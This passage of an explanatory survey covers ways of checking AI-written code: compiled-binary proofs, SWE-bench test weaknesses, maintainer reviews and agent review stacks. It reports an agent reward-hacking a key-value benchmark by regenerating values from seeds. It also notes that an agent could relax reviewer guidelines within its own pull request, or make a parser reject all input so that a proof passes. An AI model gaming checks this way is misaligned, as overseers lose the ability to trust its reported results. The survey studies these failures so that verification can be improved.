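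In a test with GPT-4.1 on customer-service tasks, the researchers made tool calls fail 30% of the time. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leftover effects, while most alternatives completed 0% to 7%. Restoring a saved checkpoint and trying again completed 53%, but this method can't undo a sent email. In a separate test, Atomix blocked all 500 emails that should not have gone out and sent all 500 that should.

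Atomix can protect only the actions that pass through it, and it relies on a correct description of what each tool reads and changes. The deployment server is therefore the safest place to check that the files being released are the ones that were tested. The test run can record a fingerprint of the files it tested, and the server can refuse any files with a different fingerprint, whoever made the last edit.

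## Proofs about compiled code in 123 open-source libraries

A matching fingerprint shows that the files going live are the tested ones, but the tests tried only some of the possible inputs. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, reported proofs that cover every input up to a size limit (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The proofs concern 123 open-source libraries that Google already tests in a project called OSS-Fuzz. Anthropic's language model Claude started from 239 of the existing tests and proved, for each one, that the compiled program does not crash on any input under 64 MB. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

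### What a fuzz test does

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. It suits code that reads files or messages from strangers, because an attacker can choose those inputs. A developer writes a short function, the entry point, that passes a block of bytes to the library. For cJSON, a small C library that reads and writes the data format JSON, the function could look like this:

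```
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    cJSON *json = cJSON_ParseWithLength((const char *)data, size);
    if (json != NULL) {
        char *text = cJSON_PrintUnformatted(json);
        free(text);
        cJSON_Delete(json);
    }
    return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer calls this function repeatedly with different bytes. Most modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and make small changes to it, so they gradually reach deeper into the library. Developers usually also compile the program with a tool such as AddressSanitizer, which stops the program when it touches memory outside its buffers. Without such a tool, reading one byte too many often has no visible effect.

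The function above never compares the result with an expected answer, so it would pass a version of cJSON that reads 7 as 5. Leaving out the comparison makes the function quick to write, since the developer doesn't have to work out the right answer for each input.

Even a long fuzzing campaign tries very few of the possible inputs. In an experiment described on kirancodes.me, a Claude agent ran a compression library more than 105 million times over a weekend, enough to try about 2.4% of all possible four-byte files.

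### From test to theorem

A fuzz test already contains most of a specification. It fixes the program to run, allows any bytes as input, and counts a crash as a failure. To get a theorem, Anthropic and Theorem replaced "the inputs we tried" with "every input under 64 MB". For a compiled program P, the property is roughly:

∀ d: size(d) < 64 MB → P exits normally on input d, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion

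This follows the wording in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). P has to exit, so a program that loops forever on some input would also violate the property. The number of inputs the theorem covers has more than 150 million digits.

To see what this adds to a test, suppose someone plants a bug in a library that reads a list of items and needs 100 bytes of memory for each:

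```
uint32_t bytes = count * 100;
item *list = malloc(bytes);
```

The variable `bytes` can't hold a number above 4,294,967,295. For 43 million items, the product is 4.3 billion, so it wraps around and the program reserves about 5 MB instead of 4.3 GB. The program then writes far past the end of that memory. If each item takes up one byte in the file, a 43 MB file triggers the bug. A fuzzer that generates files of a few kilobytes will never find it. The theorem covers the 43 MB file, so it is false for this program and has no valid proof.

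The size limit matters too. If each item needed only 50 bytes of memory, the product would wrap at about 86 million items. A file with that many items would be larger than 64 MB, so the theorem could be true despite the bug.

A fuzz test can also check results. A test for a compression library might compress data, decompress it, and assert that the result equals the original. Because a failed assertion counts as a failure, the same kind of theorem would then cover part of the library's intended behavior. How much a proof establishes therefore depends on what the fuzz test includes.

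### The model of the processor and operating system

Proving anything about a compiled program in Rocq requires a mathematical model of the machine that runs it. The project used RISC-V, a family of processors with a comparatively simple, openly published instruction set. In such a model, the state consists of the processor's registers (small, fast storage slots), the memory, and the address of the next instruction. Each instruction turns one state into the next, as an action does in a plan.

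The following RISC-V loop adds up the bytes of an input. Register a1 holds the address of the next byte, and a2 holds the address just after the last one.

```
loop:  beq   a1, a2, done    # stop if a1 = a2
       lbu   a0, 0(a1)       # read the byte at address a1
       add   a3, a3, a0      # add it to the total
       addi  a1, a1, 1       # move to the next byte
       j     loop
```

The dangerous instruction is `lbu`, because it reads memory. To prove it safe, Claude would need an invariant, which here is start ≤ a1 ≤ a2:

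1. At the beginning, a1 = start, so the invariant holds.
2. If the loop doesn't stop at `beq`, then a1 ≠ a2. With the invariant, this gives a1 < a2, so `lbu` reads a byte of the input.
3. Adding 1 to a1 therefore gives at most a2, and the invariant holds again.
4. The distance a2 − a1 shrinks by one on every pass, so the loop ends.

These four steps cover inputs of every length. If someone changed the 1 in `addi` to a 2, step 3 would fail. From a1 = a2 − 1, the loop would jump to a2 + 1, miss the stopping point and read on past the input. The failed step also shows which inputs trigger the bug, namely those with an odd number of bytes. (A fuzzer would find this one within seconds.)

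A program also depends on the operating system, for example to get memory or to exit, so the model includes the relevant behaviour of Linux. It gives each program a fixed amount of memory and treats the program as a single-threaded static binary. A static binary contains all the library code the program uses, so the proof must cover that code too.

People who verify compiled code don't have to trust the compiler. This matters in C, where the language standard leaves some operations undefined. For example, a programmer may try to detect overflow in a signed integer by testing whether x + 1 < x. The standard lets compilers assume that signed integers never overflow, so a compiler may delete the test. A proof about the compiled program applies to the instructions the compiler produced, whether or not they include the test.

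Proofs about source code have to handle such cases separately. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) used agents to help prove 22 theorems about the C source of a decompression library. The work exposed undefined behaviour when one of the decoders receives no input. The theorems apply to Clight, a simplified form of C, so applying them to the program that users run requires a trustworthy compiler.

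### Finding the proof and repairing the code

Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, whose kernel checked them. Proof-writing agents usually write lemmas and repair the ones the checker rejects, as GPT-5.6-Sol did for planning programs. *RAIN* (2026) describes an agent that works this way and proves 95.8% of the theorems in one Rocq collection and 90.3% in another, but notes that connecting a general-purpose coding agent to Rocq isn't enough by itself.

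If a proof attempt fails because the program has a bug, the code has to change. Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One, in the XML library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow a buffer, and others were logic errors.

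These fixes may be the project's most immediate benefit. A theorem about a repaired library doesn't protect anyone still using the old version, but a developer can apply the fix to the C source and compile it for any processor.

Repairs also create a risk, because the agent writing the proof can also change the program. The easiest way to make a parser safe is to have it reject every input, and Rocq would accept a proof that such a parser never crashes. Someone therefore has to review the patches or run the library's ordinary tests on them. The risk doesn't arise for libraries that Claude proved safe without changing them, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the proofs for those. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for entry points that Claude could not prove, so 239 includes only the successes.

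### How much proof it takes

The proof for the cJSON example is about 630,000 lines long, for 391 lines of C. Older projects needed far less proof for each line of code:

| Project | Code | Proof | Lines of proof per line of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, a C compiler | – | – | 8 |
| seL4, the core of an operating system | 8,700 lines | 200,000 lines | 23 |
| cJSON example | 391 lines | 630,000 lines | about 1,600 |

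The CompCert ratio comes from Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), and the seL4 figures come from *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). The older proofs also established much more, since they showed that the programs meet their specifications.

The comparison is unfair to cJSON in one respect, because 391 lines of C understate the size of the program. A line of C can compile to many instructions, and a static binary includes code from other libraries. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

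The length of a proof now has less effect on how much work people must do. Experts spent about 20 person-years on seL4, largely because they had to write the proof by hand. EconoTimes reports that the new project took a few weeks. Anthropic's report lists 15 authors. If all of them had worked on it full-time for four weeks, the total would be 60 person-weeks, or a little over one person-year. This rough estimate leaves out the computing and any earlier work on the model of the machine.

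Smaller projects have changed in a similar way. category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a Rocq proof that any transaction accepted by a blockchain can pay its fees. The proof took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025. The team now thinks agents could do more than 95% of the work, but it hasn't repeated the proof to check.

Long proofs may still take a lot of work to maintain. A new release of a library, or a new version of the compiler, can change thousands of instructions and their addresses. Rinard found that changes to a proved compiler tended to break its proofs, and the same will probably happen here. If a library changes every week, an agent would then have to repair its proof every week.

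### One property for every library

The project could cover 123 libraries because every theorem states the same property, that the code never crashes. This property means the same thing for an image decoder as for a JSON parser, so nobody had to specify what each library should compute. The entry points differ between libraries, but they already existed in OSS-Fuzz. People only had to describe the processor, the operating system and what counts as a crash, and they only had to do this once. This avoids most of the difficulty that agents had with specifications in Verus-SpecGym.

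Proofs about what a program should do require much more specification. Shlyakhtun and colleagues, for instance, needed a precondition and postcondition for each function they verified. The Anthropic project also included two proofs of this kind, which OpenNET describes:

- Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the compression format zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the document that defines the format. This was possible because engineers had agreed on a precise definition long before.
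- Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust and used Verus to prove that it follows the semantics of CPython, the standard program for running Python. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases.

The second example needed tests as well as a proof because Python has no official formal definition. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, point out that in practice "Python" means whatever CPython does. In their project, agents translated CPython's C functions into Lean line by line and tested each translation against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. They have finished 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython. The work has led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash the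 interpreter or corrupt its memory.

One of those functions shows how a proof about a copy differs from one about the compiled program. It counts the numbers in a Python range, such as 0, 3, 6, 9. The C code asserts that the step between numbers isn't zero. Every Lean proof about the copy assumes this. In a proof based on a fuzz test, a failed assertion counts as a failure, so Claude would have to prove that no input can make the step zero.

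*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), from Google, has the most ambitious specifications for compiled code so far. It verified security properties of the messaging app Signal's core library, including forward secrecy, which keeps old messages safe even if an attacker later steals the current keys. People guided an agent that wrote the specifications in Lean, and other agents then found the proofs without help. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, including the description of the processor. Doing this for each of 123 libraries would be much harder to organize than applying one shared rule against crashes.

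### What the theorems leave out

Each condition in the theorem excludes some failures. The conditions in this table come from EconoTimes and OpenNET, and the examples are illustrations.

| Condition | A failure that remains possible |
|---|---|
| The program starts at a particular entry point | a bug in a function that the fuzz test never reaches |
| The input is under 64 MB | an overflow that needs 86 million items |
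| The program runs on RISC-V | a crash only on other processors |
| The program has one thread | two threads release the same memory |
| Memory is fixed | a crash on a machine with less memory |
| The binary is static | a fault in a shared library that the system loads separately |
| The hardware follows the model | a faulty memory chip |

The RISC-V condition affects almost everyone, because most computers and phones use x86 or ARM processors, where the same C code can behave differently. Suppose a program reads a byte into a `char` variable and uses it as an index into a 256-entry table. On RISC-V under Linux, `char` normally ranges from 0 to 255, so the byte 200 selects entry 200. On x86, `char` normally ranges from −128 to 127, so the same byte becomes −56 and the program reads memory before the start of the table. A proof for RISC-V is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that the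 library is also safe on x86.

Chaudhuri and colleagues worked with 64-bit ARM instructions. In similar work on 64-bit x86, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 have announced what they believe is the first published proof covering a complete Linux process. Leip (2026) notes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that x86 is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used.

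### What people still have to trust

The trusted base of a proof is everything that could be wrong without the checker detecting it. It includes Rocq's kernel, the models of the processor and of Linux, the program that loads the binary into Rocq, and the exact statement of the theorem, but not Claude.

The Ethereum Foundation published a similar list for proofs about SP1, a system that shows a RISC-V program ran correctly. The list includes the official RISC-V model, the tools that translate this model and SP1's rules into Lean, and any axioms the theorems use.

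An error in a shared model can affect every proof that relies on it. If the Linux model wrongly assumed that requests for memory always succeed, all 239 proofs could miss crashes that happen when a request fails. But experts need to examine the model only once, and each improvement benefits every library. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing trusted components that were not previously public and has invited others to verify the work.

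### Can a proof replace code review?

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. He thinks proofs suit language models especially well because the checker will reject any nonsense they write and the agent can try again. Jason Gross, a co-founder of Theorem and an author of the Anthropic report, says in VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship* that he wouldn't know how to review 60,000 lines of code.

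One objection is that verified programs can still have bugs. The compression library that the Claude agent fuzzed over a weekend, lean-zip, is a well-known example. Its developers had used agents to prove in Lean that, for any data under 1 GB, compressing and then decompressing returns the original:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

The agent nevertheless found two bugs. Bowne and Spindler (2026) reply that both were outside the verified code and conclude that verification does eliminate bugs. That is a fair defence of the proof, but users also run the unverified parts of the program. A proof about a static binary addresses this objection better because it covers all the code reachable from the entry point, whichever library it came from.

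The lean-zip theorem covers only files that the library's own compressor produced, not the damaged or malicious files an attacker would send. It also doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, so two functions that merely copied the data would satisfy it. A compression library needs both this theorem and a no-crash theorem, which covers malicious files but allows the decompressor to return the wrong data.

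In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for the software verification company Runtime Verification, raise a broader objection. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize a software toolkit in Lean and TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that a proof covers only its formal model and specification. When a language model writes both, a successful proof doesn't establish that the real code is correct.

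This objection has less force against the 239 proofs. They are about the compiled file itself, so there is no separate model of the library that could differ from the real one. The models of the processor and Linux could still be wrong, but people can compare them with real machines. The specification is short enough to read. The remaining objection is that it covers so little. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

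In 2024, investigators discovered an extreme case, a backdoor that someone had deliberately inserted into the build of liblzma, the library that Shlyakhtun and colleagues later studied. Because the backdoor entered during the build, a proof about the compiled file would have covered it, but a proof about the source code would not. Even then, a no-crash theorem about the compiled file could still be true, since a well-written backdoor doesn't crash.

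Kleppmann accepts that choosing the right specification will become the hard part, but he expects it to be much easier than writing proofs by hand. For the libraries in this project, a proof can already replace a reviewer's search for memory errors within the theorem's limits, and it is far more thorough than a person could be. A reviewer still has to read the entry point to see what the proof covers, check that any repair keeps the library's features, and decide whether the output is right.

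## Checking a pull request: tests, reviewers and the OpenHands stack

Most pull requests come without a formal specification. An agent edits a few files in a large repository, and the project's tests determine whether the change is worth a person's time. The software company Datadog handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, according to the industry group AAIF. Human reviewers can't catch every fault in them, so it matters a lot how often the tests are wrong.

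### How SWE-bench scores a patch

The best evidence comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that imitates this situation. It contains 2,294 pull requests in which a developer both fixed a reported issue and changed the project's tests, selected from about 90,000 in 12 popular Python projects. The agent gets the issue's text and the code as it was before the fix, and must produce a patch, which is a list of lines to change.

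To find out which tests matter, Jimenez and colleagues ran the developer's tests before and after the developer's own fix:

| Group | Before the fix | After the fix | What the tests check |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL_TO_PASS | fail | pass | the patch resolves the issue |
| PASS_TO_PASS | pass | pass | the patch doesn't break anything that worked |

The scoring program applies the agent's patch to the old code, adds the developer's tests and runs both groups. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) gives the rule for success:

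accept(patch) ⇔ every FAIL_TO_PASS test passes ∧ every PASS_TO_PASS test passes

A patch is rejected if it fails any test. The median task has 51 tests of existing behaviour, but 60% of tasks have only one test of the new behaviour. The verdict on whether a patch resolves the issue therefore often depends on a single test.

### Wrong patches that pass

One SWE-bench task is to make a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn handle missing values in its x and y data. The developer's test used data with values missing from both. One agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two lists had different lengths. The patch passed the test, but it fails if only x has a missing value.

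In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) searched for such cases by having GPT-4o write extra tests, for about $1.60 per task. They ran each new test on the developer's fix and on the patches that agents had submitted. Where the results differed, two of the researchers examined the case by hand, since the new test could be wrong. They did this for SWE-bench Lite, a subset of the benchmark with simpler tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, a subset that 93 professional developers had screened for unclear issues and unfair tests.

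| | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 300 | 500 |
| Tasks whose tests proved too weak | 23 (7.7%) | 26 (5.2%) |
| Accepted patches for those tasks | 599 | 584 |
| Wrong patches among them | 170 (28.4%) | 92 (15.7%) |

The percentages in the last row apply only to tasks with weak tests, so they overstate the rate of false accepts across the benchmark. On the other hand, GPT-4o's tests probably missed some weak spots.

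The scoring program also had a bug. It misread the names of tests whose log entries ran over two lines, so it didn't count some tests properly. Yu and colleagues corrected this too, and in total found 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had accepted. The corrections affected 24.4% of the entries on the Verified leaderboard.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

A patch can pass thorough tests and still be unwelcome, for example because it is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes an experiment in which four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's code, reviewed 296 patches by five language models for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

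Maintainers' decisions are partly subjective, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR then divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%.

After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed.

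How many of these count as false accepts depends on what a pass is supposed to mean. Some patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, which tests should catch. The only problem with others was poor code quality, which SWE-bench's tests don't measure. METR also points out that the agents had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments, as a human developer would.

The newest model in the experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now far behind the best models. An earlier METR comparison was even smaller, with one model and 18 tasks, and the reviewers were METR's own staff. But its tasks were much larger. The human solutions changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later experiment.

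Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tested current models in its benchmark *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). Open-source maintainers set the grading criteria, and a patch that fails any blocking criterion gets zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These are weighted scores, not shares of mergeable patches, so they aren't comparable with METR's figures. But they suggest that satisfying a maintainer is still difficult on large tasks.

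### Correct patches that fail

Tests can also reject correct fixes. A developer who writes a test for one particular fix may check details that the issue never mentions, such as the exact wording of an error message, so a correct fix with different wording would fail.

Problems like these helped turn OpenAI against SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had introduced. According to the software company Tessl, OpenAI made its case against the benchmark a couple of weeks before METR's report of 10 March 2026. In an analysis of flawed coding benchmarks, OpenAI explains that open-source issues come from people who could discuss a change at length, so the issue, the merged code and the tests don't always match well enough to form a fair task for a model working alone.

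METR measured the rate of false rejects. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%). With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as about 19%.

Even a low rate of faulty tests becomes a serious problem as models improve. If 5% of tasks have tests that reject correct patches, those tasks make up an eighth of the failures for a model that scores 60%, but half for one that scores 90%. The benchmark is then little help in judging which of two strong models is better.

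### A database that stopped storing data

Weak tests do more damage when an agent can revise its code many times to raise a score. Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026), in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, had agents build key-value stores, which are simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. Their system, Jitskit, repeatedly designs a store, writes the code, tests it for correctness and speed, and uses the results to plan the next version. The central correctness rule was that reading a key returns the last value written to it:

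get(k) = last_put(k)

After about 12 versions without progress, the agent's key-value store suddenly became about six times faster and still passed the correctness tests. A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, read the code and found a random-number generator in the function that reads values. The benchmark produced each value from the key and a small seed, and the agent had noticed this. Its store kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value on every read, so it returned the right values without ever storing them.

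The saving in memory explains the speed. Liu and colleagues published an example specification with 250 million values of 100 bytes each, or 25 GB, and a memory limit of 8 GB. The seeds for those values would take only 4 GB, so the store wouldn't need the much slower disk.

An agent is reward hacking when it gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) traces this case to two gaps. The written requirements didn't state that the database must keep whatever the user supplies, because few people would think to write that down. The test environment also differed from the real world, where values are unpredictable.

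They add that a formal proof would not close either gap. That is true if the proof's model of the environment contains only the benchmark's values. A proof that had to cover every possible value would have failed for this store, because a short seed can't produce most values.

Liu and colleagues recommend test values that the store can't reconstruct, and tests that restart the database to check whether the data are still there. They also gave Jitskit an auditor, an agent that periodically reads the code for such tricks and writes new tests against them. Another store used a different trick, treating each key directly as a position in memory. This worked because the benchmark's keys were closely packed whole numbers, but with most real keys the store would have silently returned wrong results.

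### Property-based testing

An ordinary test checks an input that somebody chose. A property-based test states a rule and leaves the choice of inputs to a library, which tries many and reports any that break the rule. Here is such a test for the key-value store, using the Python library Hypothesis (`upsert` writes a value):

```
@given(key=integers(0, 2**64 - 1),
       value=binary(min_size=100, max_size=100))
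def test_read_after_write(key, value):
    store.upsert(key, value)
    assert store.read(key) == value
```

The store that kept only seeds would fail almost immediately. There are 2¹²⁸ possible 16-byte seeds but 2⁸⁰⁰ possible 100-byte values, so almost no value has a seed that produces it.

A more sophisticated store could keep seeds for the benchmark's values and save all others in full. It would rightly pass this test because it would always return the correct value. Its speed on the benchmark would still be misleading, so the speed test needs unpredictable values too.

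A property, like a postcondition, can be too weak. Anthropic's introduction to the technique gives a test for a sorting function that checks only whether the result is in order. A function that always returns an empty list would pass, as it did with the weakest postcondition in the section on Verus-SpecGym. Anthropic also describes an agent that looks for bugs by working out properties itself, so the user only has to name a function, file or module. A prover can also try to establish a good property for every input, as Anthropic did with fuzz tests.

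Simply telling an agent to use property-based testing may not help. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (August 2026), Luu asked agents to implement the compression format Zstd in Rust from its official description. The experiment compared 26 versions of the instructions. One gave no advice on testing, and most of the others named a technique or tool, such as property-based testing, fuzzing or Lean. Hidden tests then checked the programs.

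The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents given no advice wrote many worthless tests but still got some of the best results, because most of the specific advice made the programs worse. The agents tended to use a crude version of each technique. When told to use fuzzing, for example, they generated random inputs that mostly ran the same few parts of the code.

Luu's November follow-up, *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, found that the newer model used the techniques more competently. It is unclear whether this made its programs better, because the Zstd task had become too easy. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra got everything right in over 99% of runs for about $1, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 63% of runs for $3.50.

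Luu therefore added harder tasks. On the email protocol IMAP, agents given no advice again did well, and some techniques did somewhat better at a higher cost. On the document converter Pandoc, no version of the instructions led to fully correct code, even after about 14 rounds of work. In all these experiments the agents tested their own code, so the results don't show how useful property-based tests are for checking someone else's pull request.

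### The OpenHands verification stack

Tests can check only what somebody thought to test, so many teams add other checkers. *The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026) describes the checkers that OpenHands, the developer of a coding agent, uses and offers to its customers. The stack has two layers. The first is a critic, a small language model that scores the agent's work in progress. The second is a code reviewer and a quality assurance (QA) agent, which both check the finished pull request.

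| Checker | What it sees | When it runs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | the conversation, tool calls and other actions | while the agent works, before it submits any code | a score for how likely the run is to succeed |
| Code reviewer | the changed lines and the project's guidelines | when someone opens a pull request or marks it ready | comments, a risk level and a verdict |
| QA agent | the pull request and the running program | when someone opens a pull request or marks it ready | a report with commands, outputs and screenshots |

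The critic usually takes about a second or less to produce a score, so it can run during a session. If the score is low, OpenHands can stop the run or tell the agent to try again. According to the OpenHands documentation, retries continue until the agent succeeds or runs out of attempts.

A benchmark such as SWE-bench has tests that label every attempt as right or wrong, but everyday work rarely comes with such labels. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) explains how the company trained the critic without them:

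1. It split records of real sessions into segments. Each begins with a request from the user and ends when the agent finishes.
2. It labelled every segment for 24 features that are visible in the trace, such as misunderstanding the user or changing more than the user asked for.
3. Where possible, it added what happened to the code afterwards. For about 6% of segments, it knew whether the project had merged the pull request. For about 4%, it knew whether the code had survived.
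4. It trained the critic to predict both the features and the outcome. The feature labels let the critic learn from the large majority of segments, whose outcome nobody knew.

OpenHands says the released critic starts from Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters. The models that write the code are much larger.

OpenHands measured the critic by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing at random gives an AUC of 0.5.

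| Training data | AUC on real sessions |
|---|---|
| Benchmark-style tasks only | 0.45 to 0.48 |
| Real sessions, with merged pull requests as the sign of success | 0.58 |
| Real sessions, with surviving code as the sign of success | 0.69 |

A critic trained only on benchmark tasks was useless on real work. This result is valuable because benchmark data are much easier to get. But even the best critic put about three in ten pairs in the wrong order. Wang and Smith call its accuracy high, which seems generous.

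The critic can also choose between several attempts at the same task. OpenHands tested this on SWE-bench Verified, using only tasks where some attempts had succeeded and others had failed. Picking one of eight attempts at random gave a correct patch 57.9% of the time, and picking the one with the best score did so 73.8% of the time. A perfect critic would reach 100% on these tasks, so this one achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. In another test, accepting the first attempt whose score passed a threshold beat random choice by 17.7 points and needed only 1.35 attempts on average.

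**The code reviewer** checks for ten kinds of problem. The most important are poor data structures, security and correctness faults, missing tests and risky dependencies. It flags any change it rates as high-risk for a person to review.

Each project can add its own guidelines in a file, which the reviewer reads from the pull request's branch. This lets a team try out new guidelines immediately, but an agent could also relax the guidelines in the same pull request that the reviewer is judging. Reading the file from the main branch would be safer.

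**The QA agent** installs and builds the project, then uses the changed feature as a customer would, for example by opening a browser or sending a request to a server. If several different approaches fail, it reports what it could not verify. This must take longer than reading the changed lines, but Wang and Smith don't give the cost of a run or the number of bugs the agent finds.

Their figures for the code reviewer come from six months of use on one of OpenHands' repositories. The reviewer published over 1,000 reviews on more than 900 pull requests, and the average time to merge fell by 58%. Test coverage rose by nearly 25%, and automatic tools found fewer signs of poor code. These are the developer's own results, without a comparison group. The language models that write the code were also improving during those months, so the reviewer may not account for all of these changes.

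To measure the quality of the comments, Wang and Smith had a language model determine which suggestions ended up in the merged code. By this measure, the reviewer was approaching the precision of human reviewers. Two things make that result less convincing:

- A pull request without any comments counts as perfect precision, so a reviewer that never commented would get the top score.
- OpenHands also offers a tool that has an agent fix whatever the checkers flag and submit the code again until everything passes. An obedient agent may adopt a pointless suggestion, which would then count as a good one.

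Neither the precision figure nor the merge time shows how many bugs the reviewer let through.

### Catching more bugs or raising fewer false alarms?

A reviewer that comments on everything suspicious will find more bugs, but it will also waste people's time. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI made this choice for the code reviewer in its Codex coding agent. They deliberately accepted that it would miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers bypass a tool that is too noisy. A comment is worth making if this sum is positive:

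P(correct) × C(saved) − C(checking) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

P stands for a probability and C for a cost. Suppose that a correct comment saves an hour of debugging, that checking any comment takes five minutes, and that a false alarm loses trust worth another ten minutes. The sum is then positive if the comment has more than a 21% chance of being right. For a style comment that saves two minutes, the sum is negative even if the comment is certain to be right. Datadog's reviewer similarly looks only for reliability risks, not style, according to AAIF.

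The best balance between missed bugs and false alarms depends on the project. In software that controls a medical device, a missed bug is far worse than a wasted hour, so the reviewer should flag possible bugs even when the evidence is much weaker. Developers can adjust this balance in OpenAI's reviewer by changing its instructions. OpenAI accepts an oversensitive checker during training, when no person reads the comments.

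Giving the reviewer more context and tools can reduce both kinds of error. Most earlier systems showed the model only the changed lines and perhaps some nearby code. When GPT-5 could also read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms.

In use, the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% led to a change in the code, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests by people. Some of the remaining comments may also have been right, since authors can ignore good advice.

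Trębacz and colleagues also tested how many known bugs the reviewer found with limited compute. It still caught a large share of the serious ones, but it did consistently better on code written by people. The test could include only bugs that people had already identified, so it doesn't measure how many the reviewer misses altogether. The researchers warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

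### When the same model writes and reviews

Codex writes and reviews code with the same underlying model, so it may overlook the same mistake twice. The problem could also affect Anthropic, where Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the code for the coding agent Claude Code (Osmani, 2026, *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*). According to Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, the team aims to spend as little human time on review as it can without causing more incidents or reverts (when developers undo a change).

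paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, summarizes the process. Claude first runs the tests, and a fresh copy that hasn't seen the earlier work reads the change. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel, others vote on each finding, and the author sees only the findings that survive. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%.

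This is encouraging, though a mistake leads to a revert only if someone notices it. paddo, a developer, objects that every reviewer in the process is Claude. In paddo's own work, a different model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. These figures come from one person's logs. A second review by Claude might also have found many of the same bugs, and without that comparison it is unclear how much the change of model mattered.

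Another problem with less human review is that engineers may not understand the code, even if it is good. AAIF reports that an engineer at A Place for Mom, a company whose agents produced 3,478 pull requests in ten months, calls this "comprehension debt". Engineers there can finish two days' work in two hours, but may not know the result well enough to repair it in an emergency.

A different model can't help if it is missing the same information as the first. Krentsel and colleagues point out that adding reviewing agents doesn't eliminate false accepts when they all work from the same incomplete requirements. This makes logic bugs, where software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave, especially hard to catch. For example, if an online shop lets a customer use a single-use discount code twice, nothing crashes, and every existing test may pass.

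In December 2026, Anthropic reported that it had compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs. It tested them on known past bugs and also used them to look for new ones. The simplest methods worked best, much as agents given no testing advice did well in Luu's experiments.

Specula found far more bugs than Claude Code did alone, so simple methods aren't always better. But many of those bugs appear only after a long series of events, whereas someone who knows the shop's rule could spot the discount bug by reading the code.

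## What a checker needs inside a software engineering agent

The checkers described so far differ mainly in where their rules come from and what information about the system they have when they apply them.

| Case | Source of specification | Representation of state | Time of check | Meaning of "accepted" | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
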